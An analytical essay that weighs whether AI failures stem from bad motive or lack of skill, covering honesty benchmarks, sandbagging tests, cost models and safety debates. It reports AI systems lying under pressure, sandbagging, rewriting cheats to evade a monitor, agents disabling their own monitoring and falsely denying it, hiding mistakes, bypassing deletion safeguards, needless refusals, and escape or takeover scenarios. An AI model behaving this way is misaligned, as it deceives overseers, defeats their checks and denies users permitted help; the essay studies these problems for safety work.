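Testing a single change can also miss a real motive. In the email experiment, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first (65% of runs against 59%). After the researchers removed several of the model's other reasons for concern, the same move cut the warnings from 19% to 3%.

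Telling a model what its developer wants has little effect if the model doesn't believe it. OpenAI tried to change a model's beliefs directly by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that present a claim as fact. In some of these documents, the grader's wishes conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. The model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. A lack of skill doesn't easily explain this, because the model was capable of honesty when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

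### Comparing belief with statement

MASK, the honesty test from the previous section, compares what a model believes with what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built it from 1,500 examples, each about a fact anyone can check (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). They keep 500 of these private to detect whether developers have trained on the rest.

The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.
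2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims with each other and with the truth.

If a model's statement contradicts the belief it expresses in its neutral answers, the test counts the statement as a lie, which points to a problem of motive. If the model states a false belief that it actually holds, it is honest but wrong, which points to a problem of skill. If its neutral answers conflict, the model has no settled belief, so the test can't count its statement as a lie.

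Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. None of the leading models was plainly honest on more than 46%, because models also evaded the question or had no settled belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The negative correlation may partly reflect the scoring. A model can lie on this test only if it has a settled belief to contradict, and larger models more often have one because they answer neutral questions more consistently.

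The labels seem reasonably sound. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true, its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

MASK can mislead in other ways. A pressure prompt that offers "new evidence" might change what the model believes, making an honest answer look like a lie. Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts. Some lies may also come from obedience to the role that a prompt assigns, which calls for a different remedy than a habit of lying to please. The benchmark covers only false statements, so it would miss the silent omissions that Greenblatt complained about.

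This test is hard to apply to the invented precedent, because the assistant often has no belief about the case to contradict. If asked neutrally which court decided it, the assistant might name a different court each time. The developer can instead test what the assistant believes about its own knowledge. In one conversation, the developer asks neutrally whether it knows of any decision on the point. In another, the user is an impatient partner who demands a citation before a five o'clock filing. If the assistant says it knows of none in the first conversation but supplies one in the second, the problem is motive. If it confidently offers the same fictional case in both, the problem is probably skill.

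### Uncovering a hidden ability

A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A motive problem then looks like a skill problem. This can happen without the model planning it, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only teaches the model not to show it.

Developers can test for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on a few good examples. These are far too few to teach a model to program, so if its programs suddenly become much better, it could already program. If it improves only slowly, over thousands of examples, it was probably learning to program.

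In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can recover an ability that a model has been made to hide. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then trained the models on demonstrations of good answers without the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also recovered the ability on other kinds.

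Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked models surpassed the weaker model but stayed below their own full ability, however many examples they saw. This matters most for models that are better than any person at a task, because nobody can write good demonstrations for them. Reinforcement learning could often recover the rest of that ability if the researchers could recognize a good answer.

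Later work suggested that the test is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and a second team tried to find them. The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three remaining models.

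In the second round, the team could also fine-tune the models. One correct demonstration of a test question brought every sandbagging model up to full performance. But some innocent models improved as well, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. So a sudden improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back on purpose, because an innocent model might have needed only to see what kind of answer the test required.

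*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a way to recover hidden ability without fine-tuning. The method uses two to five pairs of examples to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates honest performance from underperformance, then shifts the activity toward honest performance. It recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance in 11 password-locked models. But the direction depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a developer who doesn't know the cause can't be sure of finding the right direction.

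Suppose the lawyer's assistant answers 60 of 100 questions with real cases and 40 with invented ones. The developer fine-tunes it on ten other questions, five answered with real cases and five with an admission that it found none. If the assistant then declines 35 of the 40 questions it had answered with invented cases and only 3 of the other 60, it could already tell the two groups apart and needed only a little training to act on the difference. If it declines 16 of the 40 and 24 of the 60, which is 40% of each, it has learned to decline more often but not when to decline.

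Taylor and colleagues' models were artificial, and models that underperform because of a goal of their own might be harder or easier to expose. But even the possibility weakens a negative result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a failure has a motive behind it, and has a test that catches 90% of motive problems and raises a false alarm for 10% of skill problems. The chance of motive after each result then depends on whether the model can hide:

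| | Chance of motive after a negative result | Chance of motive after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't hide from the test | 7% | 86% |
| The model hides from the test half the time | 29% | 75% |

A model that can hide makes the negative result about four times less reassuring, but a positive result still means much the same.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges this limit. The model usually failed when Anthropic tested how well it could carry out a secret task without revealing it. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did no better, so refusal probably did not cause the low scores. But Anthropic had not fine-tuned the model on these tasks and could not rule out sandbagging for other reasons, since the model could probably tell they were tests. Fine-tuning it to evade a monitor could have made it better at keeping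 secrets than it was before.

### Designing tests around rival explanations

Since each test can mislead, an investigator does better to start from the possible explanations and look for experiments on which they disagree. Hua and Singh (2026), in *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, did this in August for the model behind the July attack. These are four of their main questions:

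| Question | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|
| Does the model know that OpenAI doesn't want it to hack Hugging Face? | Tell it that researchers will watch its progress closely, and see whether it misbehaves less |
| How far would it go to claim success? | Put it in charge of beds at a simulated hospital, with an occupancy rate to maintain |
| Does it care about the consequences? | Use synthetic documents to convince it that, under a new law, hacking an outside company could lead to its deletion |
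| Is it driven by reward? | Convince it that the grader rewards one action, but that a different action would get it deployed |

They also want to know whether the model would sabotage OpenAI's safety research.

The first experiment separates a model that misunderstood its limits from one that knew them and went ahead anyway. Watching a model doesn't teach it the rules, so if it behaves better when watched, it presumably knew them already. If its behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might not know the rules, might not believe that anyone is watching, or might not care. The third experiment helps with the last possibility, because if the threat of deletion stops the attacks, the model can control its behavior when it has a reason to.

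The fourth experiment divides motive problems further. If a model always chooses what the grader rewards, it needs a better reward. A model that instead gives up reward to get itself deployed is taking into account what happens after the test. Hua and Singh regard that as a precondition for some of the most dangerous goals, though not necessarily bad in itself. Their plan assumes unrestricted access to OpenAI, which few outsiders will ever have. They suggest the same experiments could help explain why Claude hacked outside companies during similar tests.

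*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, reports how far this kind of investigation has progressed. The researchers read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) to find possible explanations, then changed the environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true motive in such cases, they looked for explanations that separate experiments supported. They concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because of a real disposition toward less effort, and that cheating was strategic in the leading models but not in weaker ones.

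The researchers could not settle whether Kimi believed its shortcuts went against the user's wishes. They found no evidence that it did, but flaws in the experiments limited their confidence. This may not matter much for choosing a remedy, because a disposition to avoid effort is a motive problem either way, and the developer would have to stop rewarding shortcuts. It matters more under Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, which depends on what the system knows.

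### Tests that training has spoiled

A test result is informative only if the model hasn't been trained to produce it. Suppose a developer writes 200 legal questions for which no precedent exists, finds that the assistant invents answers, and trains it on those questions until it stops. The assistant will then pass the test, but the developer can't tell from the result whether it has become more honest or has learned to decline questions that look like those 200.

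Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview calls this "Goodharting," after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Training on the test is the most obvious way this happens, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training and rerunning the test will also eventually find an adjustment that does well on that test in particular, even if the model never trains on the test.

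Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping three sets of material separate. It uses broad audits and monitoring of real use only to discover problems, and never trains on them directly. When it finds a problem, it builds a small, fixed test that reproduces the problem and uses it to try out remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. For example, when a model refused too many requests about AI safety research, Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance in its training data that made the model react to the style of a request. Correcting the imbalance required no training on safety research requests, so such requests could still serve as a fair test.

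An experiment in the same report suggests that a model can quickly find ways around a test when it gets feedback from it. Anthropic took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to escape notice. With one attempt, the model couldn't get any of the cheats below the level that Anthropic would treat as severe. When it could read the monitor's reasoning and try again, up to 50 times in all, it succeeded with about 40% of them. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Even without rewriting, the monitor did not reliably catch a model that finished only the graded part of a task, or one that stated a wrong answer confidently enough to convince the grader. The invented precedent is a failure of the second kind.

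Training can especially easily spoil the chain of thought as evidence. A developer might find a line such as "no case found, but the user expects one," which would be strong evidence of motive. If training penalizes such lines, the model may stop writing them but keep inventing cases. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of its scoring, but a technical error exposed it to scoring in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These involved computer use, office work and some science and math tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, and Anthropic is unsure how much it changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

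OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and it investigated the effects. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research accepts that the evidence rules out a huge and easily measured effect. But the effect could still have been too small for OpenAI's methods to detect and large enough to make the chain of thought much less reliable as evidence.

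### Deciding without a clear answer

Outside the lab, an investigator often has only a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 for incidents of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behavior that was only covert or only misaligned.

The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts and used a cheap language model to discard the clearly irrelevant ones, telling it to keep anything doubtful. That left 183,420 posts, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored for signs of scheming, up to a maximum of 9. A score of 5 meant the evidence was clear and a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an ordinary one. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8.

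For this second stage, the researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error whenever it was unsure. This was reasonable because people post fake screenshots, exaggerate and misread what a model did, and early versions of the scoring had produced scores that were too high. A researcher who wants to show that scheming happens at all also needs examples that would convince a skeptic.

Classifying ambiguous incidents as ordinary errors by default means that any mistakes will be missed motives. Suppose 1,000 incidents are too ambiguous to call, and 100 of them are really motive problems. The default gets 900 right, which may be the best anyone can do, but it misses all 100 motive problems. It will also tend to discard the motive problems that look most like honest mistakes, including any that a model has disguised well. That is acceptable for a cautious count of motive problems but risky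 for a developer deciding what to fix.

Agreement between raters can't remove this bias. On a sample of 52 posts, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus. But all three judged the same posts, so they could agree and still be wrong about the cause.

Developers often have far better records than a screenshot and still can't tell whether a failure came from motive or skill. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)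 reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

OpenAI is acting on both possibilities by making monitoring harder to disable, which helps whichever explanation is right, and by building tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. Stronger protection doesn't fix either fault, but it gives the company time to find out which one the agents have. The protection should also record every blocked attempt, because otherwise preventing the incidents would also remove the evidence they provide.

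Remedies that suit only one explanation are riskier. If the agents were overzealous, clearer instructions might be enough, and penalizing every change to monitoring code could make them refuse legitimate maintenance. If they were evading oversight, clearer instructions would remove their excuse but not their tendency to evade it.

A developer could try to separate the explanations by giving agents the same vague instructions in two versions of a project, one with a safety monitor in the way and one with an unrelated component that is just as easy to remove. Overzealous agents should remove both about equally often, while agents that tend to evade oversight should remove the monitor more often. The false denial would need a separate test, because zeal might explain why an agent removed a monitor but not why it denied doing so, unless it had lost track of what it had done.

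## Which mistaken diagnosis costs more?

Developers often can't tell from tests whether a failure came from motive or skill, but they still have to choose a remedy. The better choice depends on how likely each cause is and how much harm each wrong guess would do.

### Weighing the two errors

Let q be the probability that the cause is motive. Let M be the extra cost of a missed motive and A the extra cost of an assumed motive, each compared with applying the right remedy. Treating the failure as a skill problem has an expected extra cost of qM, and treating it as a motive problem has an expected extra cost of (1 − q)A. The developer should therefore treat it as a motive problem when

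q > A / (A + M)

If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%, and the developer should assume the more likely cause. If missing a motive is four times as bad as the reverse error, the threshold drops to 20%.

Multiplying the failures per month by the harm per failure and by the months until someone notices gives a rough estimate of each cost.

In an invented example, many law firms use the same AI assistant, and some of its memos omit an important case. If training has taught the assistant to hide gaps, and the developer only gives it more legal knowledge, it keeps producing 10 misleading memos a month. Each does one unit of harm, and nobody notices the pattern for a year. If the assistant instead didn't know the cases, and the developer gives it strict honesty training, it declines 200 questions a month that it could have answered. Each refusal does a tenth of a unit of harm, but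 the firms complain, and the developer corrects the mistake within a month.

| Error | Failures per month | Harm per failure | Months until noticed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed motive | 10 | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| Assumed motive | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |

The threshold is 20/140, or about 14%. The developer should treat the omissions as a motive problem even if skill is five times as likely to be the cause.

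With ten times as many needless refusals, wrongly assuming a motive would cost 200 and the threshold would rise to 62.5%. The developer should then treat the omissions as a skill problem unless the evidence for motive is fairly strong. The ranking therefore depends on how common each kind of failure is relative to the other. If the assistant instead gained ten times as many users, both costs would rise tenfold and the threshold would stay at 14%.

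### What a test is worth

Suppose q is 20% in the original example. Without a test, the developer should treat the omissions as a motive problem, because the expected cost is 0.8 × 20 = 16, compared with 0.2 × 120 = 24 for treating them as a skill problem. A perfect test would eliminate the expected cost of 16, so the developer should spend at most 16 on one.

A more realistic test might catch 60% of motive problems and raise a false alarm for 10% of skill problems. If the developer follows its results, missed motives cost 0.2 × 0.4 × 120 = 9.6 and wrongly assumed motives cost 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. The total is 11.2, so this test saves 4.8 units.

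A test is worth running only if its result could change the remedy. If the model can hide from the test half the time, the test catches only 30% of motive problems. A negative result then leaves a 16% chance of motive, above the 14% threshold, so the developer should choose the motive remedy whatever the result. With ten times as many needless refusals, even the test that catches 60% is useless. A positive result raises the chance of motive to 60%, just short of the 62.5% needed to justify the motive remedy.

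### The argument that a missed motive is worse

My invented numbers made a missed motive six times as expensive. The argument that this is usually the right order rests on four premises:

1. The harms of a missed motive stay hidden, because the model has learned to make its work look good.
2. They grow as the model gets more work and more access.
3. They are harder to reverse.
4. Over-abstention is visible to users, who complain until the developer corrects it.

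Each of these is partly true.

The harms are most likely to stay hidden where work is hard to check. A commenter on Redwood Research's post on misalignment argues that market pressure is weak there because companies mostly fix problems customers can point to. Another commenter cites an example Anthropic published, in which Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and warned that checking would cause further delay.

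But people do notice many motive problems. One programmer in the same discussion complains that several times a week Claude Opus 4.6 breaks something and then claims the test was already failing. Other users expect flattery, so they tell the model that "some moron" wrote the work they want criticized. Publicity can also bring a quick repair. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident with Replit's coding agent that was first reported on X and forced an update.

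In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI. But he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. A twelve-month delay therefore seems reasonable for a subtle omission in a legal memo, but far too long for a broken program.

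Some evidence suggests that harm grows with a model's reach. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many scheming-related incidents in the last month of their study as in the first, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. But they counted incidents that people posted, so the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI agents. Wider use also brings more needless refusals, so it doesn't show which mistake does more harm.

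Greater access is a better reason to expect missed motives to become more harmful. The same researchers saw coding agents bypass safeguards against deleting files and destroy important ones. A chatbot with the same disposition could not have done that. Suppose each of the 120 misleading memos in the example also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from a missed motive would rise from 120 to 1,320, and the threshold would fall to 1.5%. Access also makes honest mistakes more dangerous, but it doesn't usually make a needless refusal much worse.

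Whether a missed motive is harder to reverse depends on what has to be reversed, the model's disposition or the harm it has already caused. A bad disposition may be fairly easy to train away once the developer knows about it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that became misaligned after fine-tuning on trivia. These models rated their own misalignment at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.02 for the original models and 0.13 after further training to realign them. These are self-ratings by models that researchers had misaligned on purpose, so they are weak evidence about dispositions that arise over a long training process. Retraining also can't restore a deleted file or reopen a case that a client has already lost.

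Users notice some overcaution. In June 2026, PostToday's *เกินไปไหม! เมื่อ Claude Fable 5 เข้มงวดเกินจนปฏิเสธการทำงาน* (2026) reported complaints that the newly released Claude Fable 5 was refusing questions about cybersecurity and biology, and even ordinary coding work. Those refusals came from safeguards against misuse, not from honesty training, and the users knew their requests were harmless.

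A needless "I don't know" is harder to notice. A lawyer who hears that the assistant has found no precedent can't tell whether there is none, whether the assistant doesn't know of one, or whether it knows of one and has learned to hold back. The answer also looks like the honesty the developer wanted. If it took six months to notice the needless refusals in the example, wrongly assuming a motive would cost 120, the same as missing one, and the threshold would be 50%.

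### Honest mistakes that look right

In April 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggested in the Redwood Research discussion that lack of skill could be a more serious danger than lack of effort. He was discussing AI systems that do alignment research, the work of making later AI systems safe. Such a system might try hard and still make innocent mistakes because the problems are too difficult for it.

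Dai expects people to notice the lack of effort, because it also shows up in easy tasks that anyone can check. If developers then fix it, the system seems well motivated, but on the hardest problems it still produces wrong solutions that look right to both the system and its users.

The tests in the previous section wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because the system believes its own answers. The results would correctly point away from a motive problem, but a developer might mistake them for a sign that the work was sound.

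Dai's point can change the cost comparison. In the example, assuming a motive cost just 20 because I counted only needless refusals. But honesty training doesn't give the assistant the cases it lacks. Suppose it is confident in its mistaken memos, so it keeps producing 10 a month, and nobody notices for a year. That adds 120 to the cost, bringing it to 140 and raising the threshold to 54%.

The extra 120 should count only if the right diagnosis would have prevented it. A legal database might well have fixed the memos. For the research problems Dai has in mind, there may be no known way to give the system the ability it lacks, so the mistakes would continue under either diagnosis. A correct diagnosis would still help if it persuaded people not to rely on the work.

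Dai had already argued, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), that solving a legible problem can make things worse. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem remains, but they may deploy it despite problems they can't see or don't understand. Solving only the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the rest. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

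The lawyer's assistant could cause trouble in the same way. At first it often bluffs, so the lawyer checks every memo. Of 100 memos, 10 are wrong, and the lawyer catches 9 of them. The developer then fixes the bluffing, which leaves 5 honest mistakes per 100 memos. The lawyer now trusts the assistant, checks only one memo in five and catches one mistake. Four wrong memos get through instead of one, even though the assistant makes half as many errors.

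One commenter doubts Dai's assumption that visible problems stop deployment. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler," the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders deploy AI systems with obvious faults, leaving those faults in place won't delay deployment much. Dai himself mentions Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to solve some legible problems before they can solve less legible ones.

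I find Dai's warning convincing for research that nobody can check, but less so for everyday work, where someone will often notice a confident but honest mistake when they use the result. His warning is also a poor reason to ignore motive, since a badly motivated model could produce the same convincing wrong answers and be less likely to reveal its doubts.

### Plausible but poor work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Control research develops safeguards meant to prevent catastrophe even if an AI system deliberately works against its developers. Wentworth accepts that early powerful systems might do this, but he thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

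Wentworth expects a company to ask such a system how to align a far more powerful one. The system produces what he calls slop, meaning poor work that looks fine at first glance. The company can't safely test the proposal, because that would require building the more powerful system. The company believes it has solved the problem, goes ahead, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

The usual precautions might not help. If researchers ask the system to criticize its own proposal, it may give arguments that sound good but have subtle flaws, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution. Someone might also examine the system and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but the proposal could still fail.

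Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that these are real limitations, but that preventing sabotage by early systems still deserves a substantial share of safety research. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't really debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

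The slop Wentworth describes can come from a lack of skill or from a problem of motive, since scheming is only one kind of motive problem. His argument is therefore not a case for worrying about skill instead of motive. In one of his scenarios, the system flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favorite ideas. If training taught it to do that, the problem is one of motive. Greenblatt has a similar worry about a future he calls "Slopolis," where even highly capable systems do poor work that looks good. He writes that this could be mostly a problem of capability or mostly one of alignment.

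The cause matters because it determines whether greater capability will help. One participant in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a discussion of Wentworth's argument, replied that sloppy AI is in effect less powerful AI, and that more powerful AI, if aligned, would help people make fewer mistakes. That is right if the slop comes from lack of skill. If it comes from training that rewards appearances, Slopolis could persist as long as the work remains hard to grade, as Redwood Research's post points out.

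Wentworth gives developers a good reason to keep looking after they rule out scheming. But his argument doesn't show that wrongly assuming a motive does more harm than missing one, because much of the slop he fears could come from a missed motive.

### Small losses for a billion people

More than a billion people use AI, so even trivial losses can add up. If a billion people each lost one minute a month to a needless refusal, they would lose nearly 17 million hours a month, or about 1,900 years. Few would bother to complain about a lost minute, so the problem could also last longer than you would expect from the total time lost.

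Some refusals do far more harm than wasting a minute of someone's time. A lawyer can search a legal database instead, but someone with an urgent question about their medicine may have nobody else to ask. If the model could have answered correctly but refused, the harm could be as serious as that from many wrong answers.

This is a strong objection to any general claim that missing a motive does more harm than wrongly assuming one. For a popular chatbot that mostly answers simple questions, I think wrongly assuming a motive could easily be the worse error, because even a small increase in needless refusals affects a huge number of people, and users can check many of the answers themselves. For an agent that works unsupervised on a company's computers, missing a motive is more likely to be the worse error.

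The calculation also assumes that harms can be added together. Someone who thinks no number of lost minutes could outweigh one person's death or imprisonment will put more weight on the error that risks those outcomes. A different estimate of q won't settle that disagreement.

### Penalties that teach concealment

A developer who mistakes a lack of skill for a motive problem can create a motive problem. Suppose a model reports that it couldn't finish a task because the task was too hard, and the developer decides that the model is lazy and penalizes such reports. The model still can't finish the task, so it can avoid the penalty only by no longer admitting failure.

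If honesty training in the law firm example had a 25% chance of going wrong in this way, that would add 0.25 × 120 = 30 to the cost of an assumed motive and raise the threshold from 14% to 29%.

The same training could also backfire when the diagnosis is right, because a model that already bluffs can learn to bluff more carefully. If the motive remedy fails a quarter of the time, missing a motive problem gives up less benefit, so M falls from 120 to 90 and the threshold rises to 36%.

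Some evidence suggests that concealment can develop in training. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally took steps to hide their mistakes, though Anthropic did not see the final version do this. An AI company researcher in the Redwood Research discussion called this "a terrifying thing to read in a system card." The researcher thought it was reasonable to wonder whether the model had only learned to hide its mistakes better, but doubted it. The model may have started hiding mistakes because it had practiced getting errors past an unreliable overseer during training.

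Greenblatt's experience is somewhat reassuring. Given how much current models cheat, he would have expected them to cover it up more often and be less willing to admit it when asked. Penalizing suspected motives risks concealment, but doesn't seem to make it inevitable.

The developer can reduce this risk by rewarding accurate reports of failure more than false reports of success. This gives a bluffing model an incentive to stop without giving an honest model an incentive to change. The developer still needs some way to check whether the reports are accurate, which is hardest on the tasks where bluffing brings the most reward.

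### Hanlon's razor

The opposite default is Hanlon's razor, a well-known rule of thumb: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." For AI, "malice" would mean a motive problem, without implying ill will, and "stupidity" would mean a skill problem.

Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, examine two reasons for following the rule with people. The first is accuracy. Psychologists have found that people are quick to see bad motives in those they disagree with, so a rule that favors innocent explanations might correct this bias. In the formula, people's estimates of q are too high and the razor lowers them. The second reason is that people get along better when they interpret each other charitably. A false accusation can ruin a friendship, which makes A large.

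Neither reason applies easily to AI. As Brennan argued, people tend to attribute AI blunders to low ability, so their estimates of q may already be too low. According to Redwood Research's post, many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe current models are genuinely trying to do what they should. A developer who wrongly suspects a model has no friendship to repair, though needless refusals can still make A large.

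The razor is a good default only when q is below the threshold. If the two errors are equally harmful, skill problems have to be the more common cause. In the original law firm example, they have to make up more than 86% of cases. With ten times as many needless refusals, more than 37.5% is enough.

Nobody has a reliable figure for q across all AI failures. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), the study of systematic and incoherent errors mentioned earlier, gives the razor some support. It compares inconsistent failures to industrial accidents and points out that trying again often fixes them. If most failures are like this, a stable bad disposition will rarely be the best explanation. But accidents could make up most failures and still cause less total harm than bad motives do, and an overall average would be weak evidence about a particular failure. A motive problem is much more likely when an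 agent reports unfinished work as complete than when a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word.

Ballantyne and Ditto cite psychologists who think suspicion can create a vicious circle, in which suspicious people act coldly, the person they suspect responds by behaving strangely, and this seems to confirm the suspicion. Something similar could happen if penalties taught a model to hide its failures and the developer later took the hiding as proof of a bad motive.

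But Ballantyne and Ditto also warn that people with bad motives can exploit the razor by pretending to be incompetent, following the cynical maxim "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." A model could end up acting this way without planning to. If graders punish obvious cheating but forgive apparent slips, training will favor cheating that looks like a slip.

This could gradually make the razor unreliable. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 apparent slips, of which 50 (5%) are really motive problems. At that rate, treating them all as skill problems is the right policy in the original example. Further training then turns 150 obvious cheats into apparent slips, so 200 of 1,150 (17%) are now motive problems. This is above the threshold, but the developer sees only that obvious cheating has become rarer.

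## Does the answer change as systems become more capable?

In the law firm example, missing a motive cost 120 and wrongly assuming one cost 20, so a 14% chance of a motive was enough to justify the motive remedy. Most of the numbers behind those costs would change with a more capable assistant, but the changes wouldn't all favor the same remedy.

Suppose the firms switch to a stronger assistant. If it has learned in training to hide gaps, it does so in only 4 memos a month, but the firms trust it with bigger cases and its memos are more convincing. Because it also knows more law, strict honesty training would make it decline fewer questions needlessly, as long as the lawyers keep asking what they asked before. If they move on to harder questions, it might decline more, and each refusal would do more harm because few people could answer instead.

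| | Original assistant | Stronger assistant, same questions | Stronger assistant, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading memos per month | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Harm per memo | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Months until noticed | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| **Cost of a missed motive** | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Needless refusals per month | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Harm per refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Months until noticed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
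| **Cost of an assumed motive** | 20 | 10 | 240 |
| **Threshold** | 14% | 4% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same improvement in ability can raise or lower the threshold, depending on how people use it.

Capability also changes q, the probability that a given failure comes from motive. Suppose the original assistant failed 80 times through ignorance and 20 times through motive, so q was 20%. The stronger one fails 20 times through ignorance and 10 times through motive. Motive failures have halved, but q has risen to 33% because failures from ignorance fell faster. If the stronger assistant is given harder work and fails 80 times through ignorance, with motive failures still at 10, q drops to 11%.

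### Three ways the risk could rise

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt gives three reasons to expect more danger from misalignment as AI improves. He is mainly concerned with "egregious" misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them, a much worse motive problem than hiding a gap in a memo.

His first reason is that this kind of misalignment becomes more likely. More capable models can probably do more reasoning that nobody can read, so developers are less likely to detect a bad motive and train it out. Greenblatt also expects future gains in ability to come increasingly from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

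The second reason is wider use. People currently check an AI's work when a mistake would do serious damage, and they limit what it can do. Greenblatt expects them to run powerful AIs without supervision, on a massive scale and with broad permissions, because that will be very productive.

The third is that a more capable model can do more damage if it tries. It might slowly sabotage a company's computer security or safety research, or escape the company's control. Taking over the world would still require it to outcompete humanity, which is hard even for a model that has escaped.

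Only the first reason concerns the model's motive. The other two would raise the harm from a missed motive even if the model's disposition stayed the same. But wider use also raises the harm from honest mistakes, so it doesn't by itself make a missed motive the more harmful error.

Greenblatt attaches numbers to three levels of capability, which he measures by how much AI speeds up AI research and development. He expresses each risk as an equally bad chance of AI takeover:

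| Capability | Greenblatt's guess at the risk |
|---|---|
| AI makes research three times as fast | 0.25% |
| AI makes research ten times as fast | 5% |
| AI can only just do all the research without people | 25% |

He calls these guesses very uncertain, and he assumes that the company makes no special effort against misalignment beyond the obvious. They are useful mainly for showing how steeply he expects the risk to rise, by a factor of a hundred from the first level to the last.

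Greenblatt thinks egregious misalignment will probably become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk gets that high. This would give developers some time to prepare while their models are still too limited, or too closely supervised, to do the worst damage. He is less confident of this warning period if models keep reasoning in readable text. In that case, egregious misalignment might become plausible only once models are very capable, though he considers the overall risk much lower.

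### Better behavior with greater risk

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

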